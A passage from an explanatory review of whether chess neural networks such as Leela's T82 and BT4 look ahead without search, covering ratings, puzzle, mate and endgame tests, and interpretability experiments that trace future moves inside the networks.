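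Ruoss and colleagues limit the claim to games against human opponents. They add that people who played the network repeatedly might find weaknesses, because it almost always plays the same move in the same position.

Their own figures somewhat support the second explanation. Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per position, had a rating of only 2940 against programs on Lichess, although it is far stronger than any human. A rating of 2299 in that pool must therefore indicate much stronger play than the same rating among humans. The Stockfish rating comes from just 42 games, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

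Critics in early 2024 objected mainly to the time limit. Humans calculate further and make fewer mistakes when they have more time, but a network without search plays the same move however long it has, so blitz favors it most. The critics asked for games against strong players at tournament time limits, or at least for the paper to specify "blitz" in its claim. They also questioned whether this was the strongest play achieved without search, since the paper had not yet compared the transformer with Leela's best networks. The later version added T82, whose value lookup finished 119 points ahead of the transformer.

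Some of the critics' other points are weaker. They suspected that some low-rated opponents were strong players using second accounts. If so, the network lost too many rating points when these players beat it, and its true rating would be higher. Goldberg (2024), also a sceptic, accepted that the system played blitz at grandmaster level, but on a closer reading found this less surprising than he had at first.

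It is still unclear how strong these networks are at longer time limits. Miłosz and colleagues (2026) prefer "master" to "grandmaster" because they think the latter goes beyond the evidence. They note that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and that no one has tested any of these networks in classical games. The only reported games against people outside Lichess blitz are a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100.

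Jenner and colleagues put Leela's policy network at "maybe around 2400 FIDE Elo", the threshold for an International Master, though they call its strength tricky to estimate. The 270M transformer has almost the same tournament rating as T82's policy head, so by the same guess it would play at about that level too. The evidence supports calling the transformer grandmaster-level in online blitz. No classical games support that label, and human opponents would probably do better in classical chess because they can use the extra time and the network can't.

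### What a rating gap leaves open

A low rating without search doesn't show that a network lacks foresight, because one bad move can lose a game that the network has otherwise played well. Suppose a network plays exactly as well as the full program on 94 moves out of 100, and each of the other six loses the game. In games of 40 moves, it would avoid these blunders about 8% of the time and average half a point in those games. Its score would be about 4%, the same as the prediction for Leela's policy head. Another network could score 4% without making an obvious blunder, by choosing slightly worse moves throughout because it cannot plan far ahead.

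Ruoss and colleagues asked players of at least National Master level to review the 270M transformer's games, and the players attributed most of its losses against programs to a single tactical mistake in each game. In one such game the transformer, playing Black, took a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White pushed a pawn from g3 to g4, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened a path for the white queen to capture it. Black lost the bishop three plies after taking the pawn.

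The same reviewers found that the transformer often gave up material for a lasting advantage. In one game it correctly gave up a rook for a minor piece (a bishop or knight). In another it sacrificed two pawns because White's bishop couldn't stop both of the transformer's remaining pawns from reaching the last rank, and its play matched Stockfish's analysis. However, the network can also miss a refutation that is three plies deep.

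Some of the transformer's sacrifices were unsound. It once gave up a knight to expose the enemy king, a mistake according to Stockfish, and won only because its opponent erred six moves later. In a third game it captured a knight with a rook and rated Black's position as better, while Stockfish rated White's as better. On its next move, the transformer's evaluation changed to match Stockfish's. With search, it would have examined that later position before choosing the capture. These games were hand-picked, so they show that both sound and unsound sacrifices occur, but not how often.

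Braun's figures also fit the idea that short-range mistakes account for much of the gap, but they don't establish it. A search of 100 simulations, which looks at only about 100 positions, supplied half of the 1,593 points that search added to his network. But even a search that small can follow one line quite deeply, and it relies on the value head's long-range evaluation wherever it stops, so the gain doesn't show how far ahead the corrected mistakes lay.

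Playing strength does not rise and fall with tactical skill either. Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of BT4 on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Only tests on positions with known answers can separate tactical skill from overall playing strength.

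## Mates, puzzles and endgames with known answers

When the best move in a position is known for certain, a researcher can mark a network's choice as right or wrong without playing out the game. Most of this evidence comes from Lichess puzzles, but in nearly all of them the benefit of the right move appears within a few moves. Forced mates of known length test networks on longer sequences, and some of the endgames that computers have completely solved take dozens of moves to win.

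### Puzzles

Ruoss and colleagues tested every player in their tournament on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, and Monroe and colleagues later tested BT4 and an older convolutional network on those puzzles. The first two rows below come from Ruoss and colleagues and the last two from Monroe and colleagues.

| Network | Policy head's top move | One-ply value lookup | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
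| Leela (T82) | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Leela (convolutional) | 82.1% | 92.5% | – |
| Leela (BT4) | 93.5% | 97.2% | – |

A player choosing at random among about 30 legal moves would find the first move of a puzzle about once in 30 tries and would almost never complete the line, so luck explains almost none of these results. Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model that received the moves of each game as text. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles, more than AlphaZero's policy head.

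Search still helps a great deal. T82's policy head fails 11.4% of the puzzles, while the full program with 400 simulations fails 0.4%. For AlphaZero, search cuts the failure rate from 43.9% to 4.4%. As in the tournaments, though, a better network makes up for some of the missing search. BT4 fails only 2.8% with one-ply value lookup, fewer than AlphaZero fails with search.

Value lookup beats the policy head in all four networks, by 26 points for AlphaZero but by less than 4 for BT4. One likely reason is that the lookup starts a ply further into the solution.

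Differences of a percentage point or two between papers mean little. Ruoss and colleagues report 95.4% for their 270M transformer, Monroe and colleagues report 94.2% for the same model on the same puzzles, and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports 93.5%. These differences may come from small variations in the testing set-up.

Monroe and colleagues consider the puzzle set close to saturation, but despite the high averages, networks still fail many hard puzzles. Lichess rates each puzzle by how often people solve it, and the ratings in this set run from 399 to 2867. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4's policy head on two larger sets, where it solved 93.9% of 100,000 ordinary puzzles but only 60.0% of 20,000 puzzles rated 2400 or higher. These ratings measure difficulty for humans, so they don't show how well the network handles longer lines.

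Most of BT4's failures were narrow. The 100,000 puzzles required 231,739 choices, and BT4 got 6,840 of them wrong, or 3%. Since it failed about 6,150 puzzles, at least 5,460 of those failures involved only one wrong move. BT4 ranked the correct move second in 71% of the wrong choices, and sixth or lower in fewer than 3%.

Every puzzle contains a winning tactic, so puzzles don't test whether a network avoids unsound sacrifices. A network that sacrificed whenever the enemy king looked exposed would get credit each time the sacrifice worked and would never face a position where it fails. This may partly explain why the copy of BT4 trained only on puzzles got better at them while its playing strength fell. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the drop more generally to training on positions that don't come from the network's own games. A fairer test would pair each puzzle with a near-copy in which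 one extra piece refutes the sacrifice, such as a black bishop that can block the h-file after the knight moves to g6.

### Mates in one to five

Miłosz and colleagues also measured how BT4's accuracy changes with the length of a forced mate. They used 20,000 Lichess positions for each length from one to four moves, and all 4,465 Lichess puzzles with a mate in exactly five. The network had to keep the mate available at every turn.

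The final column of the table estimates how often the network gets only the first move right.

| Mate in | Plies to checkmate | Whole line solved | Estimated success on the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 5 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 9 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The estimate relies on the network seeing the new board after every reply. To solve a mate in five it makes five separate choices. After a correct first move and the opponent's reply, a mate in four remains. If that position is about as hard as those in the mate-in-four set, then

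share of mates in five solved = success on the first move × share of mates in four solved

and dividing 58.0 by 77.2 gives about 75%.

The assumption may make 75% too high, because the remaining position may be easier than an ordinary mate in four now that the move that broke open the king's defences has been played. It may also make 75% too low, since long mates may tend to arise in complicated positions, which would make the remaining position harder. The figure for mates in five is the least certain because Miłosz and colleagues assembled that set differently. The network must get the first move right to solve a line, so 58% is a firm lower limit.

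Longer lines also give the network more chances to make a mistake, but that explains only part of the decline. BT4 chooses correctly in 97% of all puzzle positions. At that rate it would complete 86% of five-move lines, but it completes 58%, so the early choices in a long mate must be harder than average.

The network is also less confident in the longer mates. Miłosz and colleagues calculated the probability that BT4 would play the whole winning line if it picked each move at random according to its policy probabilities. The geometric mean over the puzzles falls from 0.915 for a mate in one to 0.344 for a mate in four and 0.161 for a mate in five. Dividing 0.161 by 0.344 gives a typical probability of 47% for the first move of a mate in five. The correct move is therefore often the network's first choice, but without a large lead over the alternatives.

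BT4's estimated success on the first move declines by between 1 and 10 points with each move added to the mate, with no sudden failure at any length in this range. A program that looked exactly five plies ahead and guessed beyond that would instead do well up to a mate in three and drop sharply at a mate in four.

A single pass often finds a move whose benefit comes nine plies later, though learned patterns could account for many of these moves. Forced mates often start with a check, and a position usually allows only a few checks. Ruoss and colleagues similarly think their own transformers solve puzzles entirely by evaluating the current position well.

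A network that misses a mate may still have played a good move. In a position with a mate in five, for example, it may win the opponent's queen instead and go on to win the game.

### Endgames that tablebases have solved

An endgame tablebase lists the result of every position with a small number of pieces, assuming best play by both sides. Some of these results depend on very long plans. A king and queen can need 35 moves to force checkmate against a king and rook, far more than in any of the puzzles.

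In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested two early Leela networks on all three- and four-piece endgames in which the choice of move can change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The table gives the stronger network's mistakes per 100,000 positions, calculated from their counts.

| Pieces besides the two kings | Positions tested | Policy head alone | With 400 simulations |
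|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 150 | 1.8 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 254 | 2.9 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 10 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 441 | 8.9 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 142 | 0.3 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 240 | 3.6 |

Across all six endgames, the policy head alone made one mistake in about 430 positions, while the program with 400 simulations made one in about 29,000. In the simpler three-piece endgames, the policy head made five mistakes in 54,031 positions, all with king and pawn against king, and the search corrected every one.

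Training made at least as much difference as search. The weaker network had received 60 updates since its random start. Its policy head made mistakes in 10% of the four-piece positions, and searching with 400 simulations reduced that to 0.83%. The stronger network's policy head made mistakes in 0.23% without search. In every four-piece endgame except queen against rook, it made fewer mistakes than the weaker network did with search.

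Haque and colleagues also examined whether mistakes become more common as the end of the game gets further away. They measured the distance for a winning position as the number of plies to checkmate, and for a drawn position as the length of the longest loss that a wrong move would allow. In queen against rook, the policy head made mistakes at short distances as well as long ones. The search corrected all the short-distance mistakes but left some at long distances. The fewer positions the tablebase had at a given distance, the more often the policy head made mistakes there.

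This suggests that lack of experience limits the network more than distance does. The network probably had fewer examples of rare distances to learn from, but Haque and colleagues left counting how often each kind of position occurred in the training games to future work. Rarity and distance may also be correlated, so their data don't fully separate the two.

The low error rates are weaker evidence of long-range planning than they seem. The test weights all positions equally, including easy ones where a player can simply capture an undefended piece. It also doesn't require progress, so a network could shuffle its pieces in a won endgame without ever making a "mistake" by this definition. The game could then end in a draw, because either player can claim one after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Haque and colleagues also note this problem, but leave it for later.

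Small error rates can also add up. If the policy head had a 0.254% chance of a mistake on each move of a 35-move win with queen against rook, it would give up the win about 8.5% of the time. The real figure could be quite different, because positions in a game are not a random sample from the tablebase.

Haque and colleagues examined a few mistakes in detail, and in two of them the policy and value heads ranked the moves differently. In one position, the policy head gave a drawing queen move a probability of 10.7% and the winning queen move 9.7%. The value head rated the position after the winning move at 0.35 and the other at 0.01, so one-ply value lookup would have found the win. In the second position, the policy head correctly ranked a pawn move first, by 35.6% to 34.8%, but the value head gave a slightly higher rating to a king move that only draws. The program still played the king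 move with 1,600 simulations, and settled on the pawn move from about 2,700, when the search was deep enough to confirm the win. A small search can therefore make the choice worse if the value head is inaccurate.

These results are for networks from 2021, an older generation than T82 and BT4. Newer networks may well make fewer mistakes, and endgames with five to seven pieces would test them harder.

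### A fortress, a trapped rook and a king walk

Monroe and Chalmers present three positions as evidence that a network can judge long-term features that conventional engines miss. Their network, CF-240M, has 243 million parameters and learned from Leela's self-play games.

The first position comes from a computer tournament game in which Leela, using a similar network with search, defended against Stockfish. Leela could build a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break down. Only one king move holds the draw. CF-240M gives that move a probability of 92.8%, and estimates a 76.3% chance of a draw and a 21.5% chance of a loss. Stockfish, after searching 11 billion positions, still rated the game at +7, an advantage of roughly seven pawns. Its rating stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw.

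In a position from another game between the two programs, Black can push a pawn to b4 and trap White's rook on b3. CF-240M gives this move the highest probability, 37%. Monroe and Chalmers removed White's pawn from b2, which gives the rook a way out. The probability of the push fell to 4.8%, and a rook move became the most probable. Black's predicted score, which counts a draw as half a win, fell from 0.67 to 0.56, even though White had one pawn fewer.

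That comparison is the most informative part of the three examples. It changes one piece and shows that the network's choice depends on whether the trap works. A general preference for pawn pushes, or for positions with more material, would not produce this result. The puzzle collections lack paired tests of this kind.

The third position comes from a well-known game between the grandmasters Nigel Short and Jan Timman. Short, playing White, walked his king from h2 to g3, f4 and g5 to join the attack while many pieces were still on the board. A king normally stays behind its pawns at that stage. CF-240M chooses the right move at each of White's turns. It learned from games between computers, so it is unlikely to have memorised this one. But it chose each step from a new position, and once the king has reached f4, the next step may be much easier to find than the first. Monroe and Chalmers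 don't give the probabilities for these moves.

Three chosen positions can show that a network is capable of such moves, but not how often it finds them, because nobody counted the fortresses it missed or the king walks that would have lost. Leela had already done well in the two tournament games with its search on, which makes them favourable examples. The fortress and the trapped rook also don't require the network to represent a long line of play. The network only needs to recognise a lasting feature of the position, such as a rook with no way out, that usually decided the result in its training games.

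### Won games that the network does not finish

The transformers of Ruoss and colleagues sometimes fail to win positions that they correctly evaluate as winning. The proposed cause is that Stockfish's labels score every forced mate at 100%, however long it takes. In their example game, the smallest transformer chose a mate in five over a mate in three. A slower mate is still a win, but each extra move adds a chance of a blunder or a repeated position.

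Besides hiding the length of a mate, the labels can hide the difference between a mate and a large material lead. Ruoss and colleagues divided the winning percentages into 128 equal bins, so the top bin holds everything above about 99.2%. By their formula, a lead of about 13 pawns is enough to reach it. A position with two extra queens can therefore share a bin with a mate in one, and training does almost nothing to make the network prefer the mate.

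This account is plausible, but Ruoss and colleagues did not test it directly. They give one example and do not report how often their networks failed to win from winning positions. One could test it directly by training a second network on labels that fall slightly as the number of moves to mate increases, then comparing how often the two networks win from such positions.

Their remedy, which lets Stockfish choose the move in overwhelmingly won positions, doesn't test the explanation either, because replacing the network with a search would help whatever the cause. It also means the transformers' ratings include some help from Stockfish in finishing games. The network has no record of earlier positions, so a separate rule sets a move's winning percentage to 50% if it would repeat a position for the third time. That rule works only one move ahead, so an opponent can still steer the game towards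 a forced repetition.

Networks trained on self-play can also show little preference for the fastest win. Miłosz and colleagues show an endgame in which exactly one of White's 24 legal moves gives checkmate. BT4's value head rates a White win as almost certain. Its policy head ranks the mate first with 68.7%, but gives another 26.6% to a rook check that doesn't mate. Without search, the network plays its top-ranked move, so it would give mate here. Still, the large share for the other check suggests that training put little pressure on the network to win at once.

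Self-play teaches some preference for quick wins, because it labels positions with the results of actual games. A program that needs forty more moves to win has more chances to make a mistake than one that can mate immediately, so slow wins have slightly worse average results. Stockfish's labels don't include even this weak signal. Leela's developers later added an output that predicts how many plies remain in the game, which could help a program choose the shorter of two equally certain wins.

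Training that gives near and distant wins the same value lets a network sacrifice a knight for a benefit many moves later, but it also gives the network little incentive to finish quickly.

### Positional sacrifices in whole games

None of the studies cited here measures how often a policy network makes positional sacrifices in whole games, or how many of those sacrifices are sound.

The closest evidence comes from chess masters who reviewed the 270M transformer's games. They gave examples of such sacrifices but did not count them. The transformer also picks each move by comparing its predictions for all legal moves, so its games don't show what a policy head would play from a single forward pass.

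Even the clearest of these examples is hard to classify. In a game that the reviewers say contains a correct long-term sacrifice, the transformer, playing Black, gave up a rook for a knight on move 23. By move 27, eight plies later, it had won a bishop for a knight and captured two pawns, so it had recovered all the material by the usual piece values. Black might have had to wait longer against a stronger defence, but the game as played doesn't show that the network was willing to stay behind in material for long.

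To count sacrifices properly, researchers would need many complete games in which a policy head plays alone. They would pick out the moves after which the player stays behind in material for, say, twenty plies, exclude pieces lost by accident, and judge whether each remaining sacrifice was sound. They would also need to do the same for the full program with search, to see whether the policy head sacrifices less often or just less accurately.

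Judging soundness would be the hardest step, because no tablebase covers positions with so many pieces. An engine's evaluation may be wrong in the positions that matter here, as Stockfish's was for over 100 moves in the fortress game. Having strong programs play out each position many times would give a better answer but take much more computation.

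## Evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's network

A puzzle score shows which move a network chose, but not how it chose it. To find out whether the choice depends on later moves, researchers have to examine and alter the network's intermediate values. Jenner and colleagues did this for T82, and Cruz extended their experiments to longer lines. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied a different method to BT4. All three studies examined the policy network's choice in a single pass.

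### One token per square

T82 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Similarly, T82 keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares of the board. At first, each list encodes the piece on the square and the squares that a piece could reach from there in one move. The lists then pass through 15 layers, each of which updates them.

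The network moves information between squares through attention. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. Each weight sets how much information moves from one square to another. The network computes about 1.5 million of these weights in a single pass.

The final score of a move depends only on the lists for two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). In the g6 puzzle, anything the network has computed about the rook, the h-file and the black king must therefore reach the knight's square or g6 by the last layer to affect the knight move's score. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also keep information about future moves on the squares where those moves start or end, which would be d4 or h4 for the rook's mating move.

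The original network receives earlier positions from the game along with the current one, so any position altered for the experiments would have needed an altered history as well. Jenner and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network to use only the current position, and it played as well as before.

### Patching, ablation and probes on the g6 puzzle

Activation patching replaces some of the network's internal values, called activations, with those from a "corrupted" copy of the puzzle, which has a small change that makes the solution fail. In the g6 puzzle the change is on h6, which lies between the rook's mating square and the black king. Researchers run the network on both positions, then rerun it on the original, overwriting the activations for one square at one layer with those from the corrupted copy. If the knight move loses much of its probability, the network's choice depended on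 information that the square held at that layer.

Ablation removes a value instead of replacing it. For example, a researcher can set to zero only the attention weight that carries information from h4 to g6, then check whether the network still ranks the knight move first.

A probe is a small, separate classifier that learns to read information from the network's activations. In this puzzle, it receives the activations for g6 and must identify h4 among the 64 squares. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Patching and ablation test whether it does.

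The effect of both kinds of intervention is measured as the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. A drop of 1.88 lowers a probability of 50% to 13%, but lowers 90% only to 58%. A large average drop therefore doesn't mean that the network changes its move in most puzzles.

### The choice of puzzles and changes

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions last at least three plies. To exclude positions that simple patterns would solve, they discarded every puzzle in which a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also required T82 to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the weaker network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original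 set.

The small network also helped choose the corrupted positions. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. A suitable change had to bring the solution's probability in T82 below 10% while lowering its log odds in the small network by no more than 0.2. Among the suitable changes, the program chose the one that altered the small network's move probabilities least.

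This procedure isolates whatever T82 computes that the small network does not. It probably also steers the experiment towards later moves, because a change that spoils the first move without an obvious reason will often do so by spoiling the follow-up. Any network that responds correctly to the change must carry that information somewhere. The experiment can show where the information is and how it reaches the final choice.

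### The target square of the third ply

In the g6 puzzle, patching has the largest effect on h6 in the early layers, on h4 in the middle layers and on g6 in the late layers. The averages over all the puzzles follow the same order. The early and late effects are expected, since the altered square is the only difference in the input and the network computes the final score partly from g6. The middle effect is surprising because it shows that the network's choice of move depends on a square that no piece will reach until the third ply.

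At layer 10, patching the third ply's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first ply's target. These averaged only 0.55, equivalent to the correct move's probability falling from 50% to 37%. The gap is more impressive because each puzzle's comparison value is the largest of about 61 effects.

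The target square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect when it was a separate square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that removing the opponent's best reply may not make the player's first move look worse. They also don't know why the network seems to store this information more on target squares than on starting squares.

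### Heads that link the plies

Jenner and colleagues then patched the outputs of all 360 attention heads, one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest attention weight carried information from the third ply's target square to the first ply's target square. If the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles. In the g6 puzzle, this weight carries information from h4 to g6, which they describe as "backward in time".

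Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 takes a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The single weight mattered less in most puzzles, though, so the network must either have other routes for the information or solve those puzzles differently.

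A second group of heads seems to work in the opposite direction, from a future move to its consequences. The weights of these "piece movement heads" resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks by inspecting the weights. They suspected the network uses these heads to compute what a piece would attack after moving.

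To test this, they blocked the information leaving the third ply's target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that would land there. For example, if a rook would land on h4, they stopped the rook heads from moving information from h4 to any square except d4, where the rook starts, so that the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or the information from a random square, had little effect.

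This test used only lines longer than three plies, so that there were still consequences to work out after the third ply. The g6 puzzle illustrates the intervention but was not part of the test because its line ends in mate at the third ply.

### Reading the third ply with a probe

The probe copies the way an attention head computes its weights. Let h(y) be the network's list of numbers for square y, and let t be the target square of the first ply. The probe gives each square y the score

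(U h(y)) · (V h(t))

where U and V are matrices that the probe learns. (This leaves out a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.) The square with the highest score is the predicted target of the third ply. A second probe of the same form then predicts the starting square.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. From the activations after layer 12, it correctly predicted the third ply's target square in 92% of the test puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of T82 with random weights, so most of the probe's accuracy must come from what T82 learned in training rather than from the probe itself.

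The choice of puzzles makes such a high figure possible. T82 solves all of them, and each has a single winning line with a predictable reply. An ordinary position may have several reasonable continuations, which would leave no single third ply for a probe to find.

### Stronger effects when the opponent captures

In 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply captures the piece the player has just moved, as the pawn captures the knight on g6. After filtering, the share was 83%. Jenner and colleagues attribute the increase to sacrifices, which may be especially hard for the small network.

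The effects were generally much stronger in these puzzles. In the remaining 17%, L12H12 mattered less, and its single link from the third ply to the first mattered less than its other 4,095 weights combined, so the head may have a different function there. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because sacrifices depend more on look-ahead in general or because the parts they found specialise in sacrifices.

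An opponent's capture on the same square doesn't always mean the player sacrificed a piece. If a bishop takes a bishop and a pawn recaptures, the player has lost nothing overall. A player can also sacrifice a piece by leaving it undefended elsewhere on the board. Splitting the puzzles by material balance would separate these cases, but the published comparison uses only the target squares. Even so, the clearest internal signs of look-ahead come from the kind of line where forcing sacrifices are common.

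### Five and seven plies ahead

Cruz used the same fine-tuned version of T82 to study longer lines and sorted the puzzles by the order in which the pieces' target squares appear. The g6 puzzle belongs to set 112 because the knight and the pawn land on one square and the rook on another. The effect of patching the fifth ply's target square depended heavily on the set.

| Set | What happens at the end of the line | Effect of patching the fifth ply's target |
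|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player continues on a new square | Strong |
| 11234 | The opponent replies on a new square, and the player continues on another | Moderate |
| 11233 | The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | Barely visible |

Among these sets, 11223 shows the strongest trace of the fifth ply. In its lines, the player gives the opponent a capture on each of two successive turns before the fifth ply.

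The third ply follows the same ranking. The seventh ply follows it only in part, and some results for single heads don't fit it. Cruz still concludes that the network handles the player's third, fifth and seventh plies in similar ways. Head L12H12 supports this, since in some sets it carries information to the first ply's target directly from the fifth ply's target, and in a few sets weakly from the seventh's.

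L12H12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate. In five-ply lines without a mate, another head in the same layer, L12H17, does more to carry information from the third ply back to the first.

The evidence for the seventh ply is thin. Cruz had to relax the filter to get about 2,200 seven-ply puzzles. The small network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be predictable. In the set 1123456, the probe's accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh ply it was only slightly better than on a random network. Patching the seventh ply's target had a small effect in most sets. The "seven moves ahead" in the paper's abstract is therefore the furthest distance at which Cruz found any evidence of look-ahead, and T82 does not reliably represent lines of that length.

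BT4 often finds the first move of a nine-ply mate, but no one has traced future moves that far ahead inside T82. BT4, the stronger network, may represent longer lines. It may also find many long mates without representing their last plies.

In the set 12345, the probe predicted the opponent's fourth ply less accurately than the player's fifth. This fits poorly with the idea that the network plays a line through in order, since a program that simulated the game one ply at a time would need the fourth ply before it could work out the fifth. The network may represent the opponent's plies in a form that this probe decodes poorly, or it may identify a strong later move without computing exactly how the opponent will reply before it.

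### The same puzzle inside BT4

The experiments on T82 began with a guess about which squares would matter. Lin and colleagues instead broke BT4's computation into small parts and looked for those that affected the chosen move. They studied the same version of BT4 that Miłosz and colleagues later fine-tuned.

They trained replacement layers that approximate the output of each of BT4's layers as a sum of "features". Each layer has 16,384 features for its attention and as many for the rest of its computation, but only 30 of each are active on a square at a time. To interpret a feature, they looked at the squares that activated it most strongly, then checked some of their interpretations with explicit rules. One feature was active only on squares with an enemy knight, which matched its label exactly. Tactical features matched their labels less closely, with between 64.5% and 98.3% of activations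 fitting the label.

To explain a particular move, they remove one feature at a time, record how the move's probability changes, and keep the features with the largest effects. They then measure how these features influence one another to produce a diagram they call a reasoning pathway.

For the knight move to g6, the pathway contains both information about the h7 pawn's protection of g6 and a group of features on h4 that represent the rook's attack. Other features carry this information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues proposed the same route for T82, so their result is less likely to depend on one network or one method. But this is a single worked example, and Lin and colleagues don't count how many other puzzles contain such a route.

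The researchers also examine a sacrifice in a more complicated middlegame position. Moving a knight to e5 is the only way for White to keep the advantage, and BT4 gives it the highest probability, 42.7%. The features in the pathway behind this choice relate to a later queen check on f7, an open file for a rook, the development of a bishop and a likely reply by Black's queen. The network thus seems to combine specific future moves with general advantages, as a player might in a positional sacrifice. However, the pathway does not explicitly represent the coordination of the knights on c3. The feature labels are the researchers' interpretations, so they may make the computation sound more like human reasoning than it is.

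The main case study by Lin and colleagues shows a weakness that search would correct. White can give mate in one by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture on g7 35.8%, so without search it would miss the mate. When they removed White's own pawn from g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Removing only the feature that marks this pawn had almost the same effect. They conclude that BT4 gave too much weight to defence. BT4 very rarely misses a mate in one, but this example shows that the network can hold much of the information about a winning attack and still choose the wrong move because of an irrelevant pawn.

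The replacement layers are also imperfect copies. They account for more than 60% of the variation in each layer's output, and the fit is worse for attention in the middle layers. In T82, the third ply's target square had its largest effect in the middle layers, so the pathways may miss part of the computation that matters most for look-ahead.

### Whether the network weighs two lines

Cruz also looked for signs of search in the full sense, meaning a comparison of several lines, in positions where T82 gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each move had to lead to a reply and a third ply that were both predicted with confidence. Further conditions excluded checkmates and kept the important squares of the two lines separate. Of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the conditions.

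Patching the first target square of one line consistently made the network favour the other line's first move. Patching the target square of the line's third ply, which corrupted the network's information about the follow-up, often did the same.

The third-ply result is the more informative of the two, but the network could produce it without comparing the lines directly. Because the move probabilities add up to one, lowering one move's score raises the other's probability. Two separate computations, each supporting its own first move, would produce the same result once the policy head combined them. L12H12 behaved this way, carrying information within each line but not between them.

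BT4 shows a similar separation. Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves and found that the two sets shared, on average, only 7% of their combined features. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.6%. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67% on average, but those in the rival move's pathway by only 1.8%.

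This is search in a loose sense, because the network evaluates more than one option and favours the better one. A tree search also uses what it finds in one line to decide which line to explore next, and neither study found this in Leela's networks.

### Whether longer lines need deeper layers

If the network worked through a line step by step, longer lines might need more layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so the same network can play like a weaker or stronger person. Litman studied a version with 23 million parameters and eight layers.

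Litman removed each attention head in turn at ratings from 700 to 2500 and measured how much a move's score changed. Litman then calculated the average layer of the heads that mattered, weighted by effect size. This average moved deeper as rating increased for every type of move tested, even blunders. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, it moved 0.88 layers deeper.

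Litman then tested whether the size of the shift depends more on the number of plies to look ahead or on a temporary loss of material. For each type of puzzle, the table gives the shift for the solution minus the shift for the network's best other move in the same position.

| Type of puzzle | Extra shift, in layers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in one | 0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Mate in two | 0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
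| Mate in three | 0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| Long solution without mate | 0.097 | 0.044 to 0.145 |
| Sacrifice | 0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.513 | 0.480 to 0.546 |

As the rating rose, the computation shifted no more for longer mates than for shorter ones, and sacrifices showed no measurable extra shift. This is some evidence against the idea that a stronger player's network adds a layer of computation for each further ply. The experiment measures only this shift, so it doesn't show how many layers a mate in three needs. Maia-3 was also trained to imitate people, so the result may not apply to T82, where Cruz found the limit near the seventh ply.

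### Could pattern matching produce these results?

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a reply to Jenner and colleagues, disputes that their results show an algorithm or a form of reasoning. The results could instead come from a learned pattern like the one described earlier for the g6 puzzle, where one condition is that the rook can safely reach h4.

The patching result for h4 does little to rule this out, because h4 is a natural place for a pattern matcher to store whether that condition holds. The probe has the same weakness, because it can read h4 from a pattern that marks h4 as the follow-up square, whether or not the network has worked out the line. The probe's 92% accuracy over thousands of different puzzles means only that the patterns would have to mark the follow-up square consistently.

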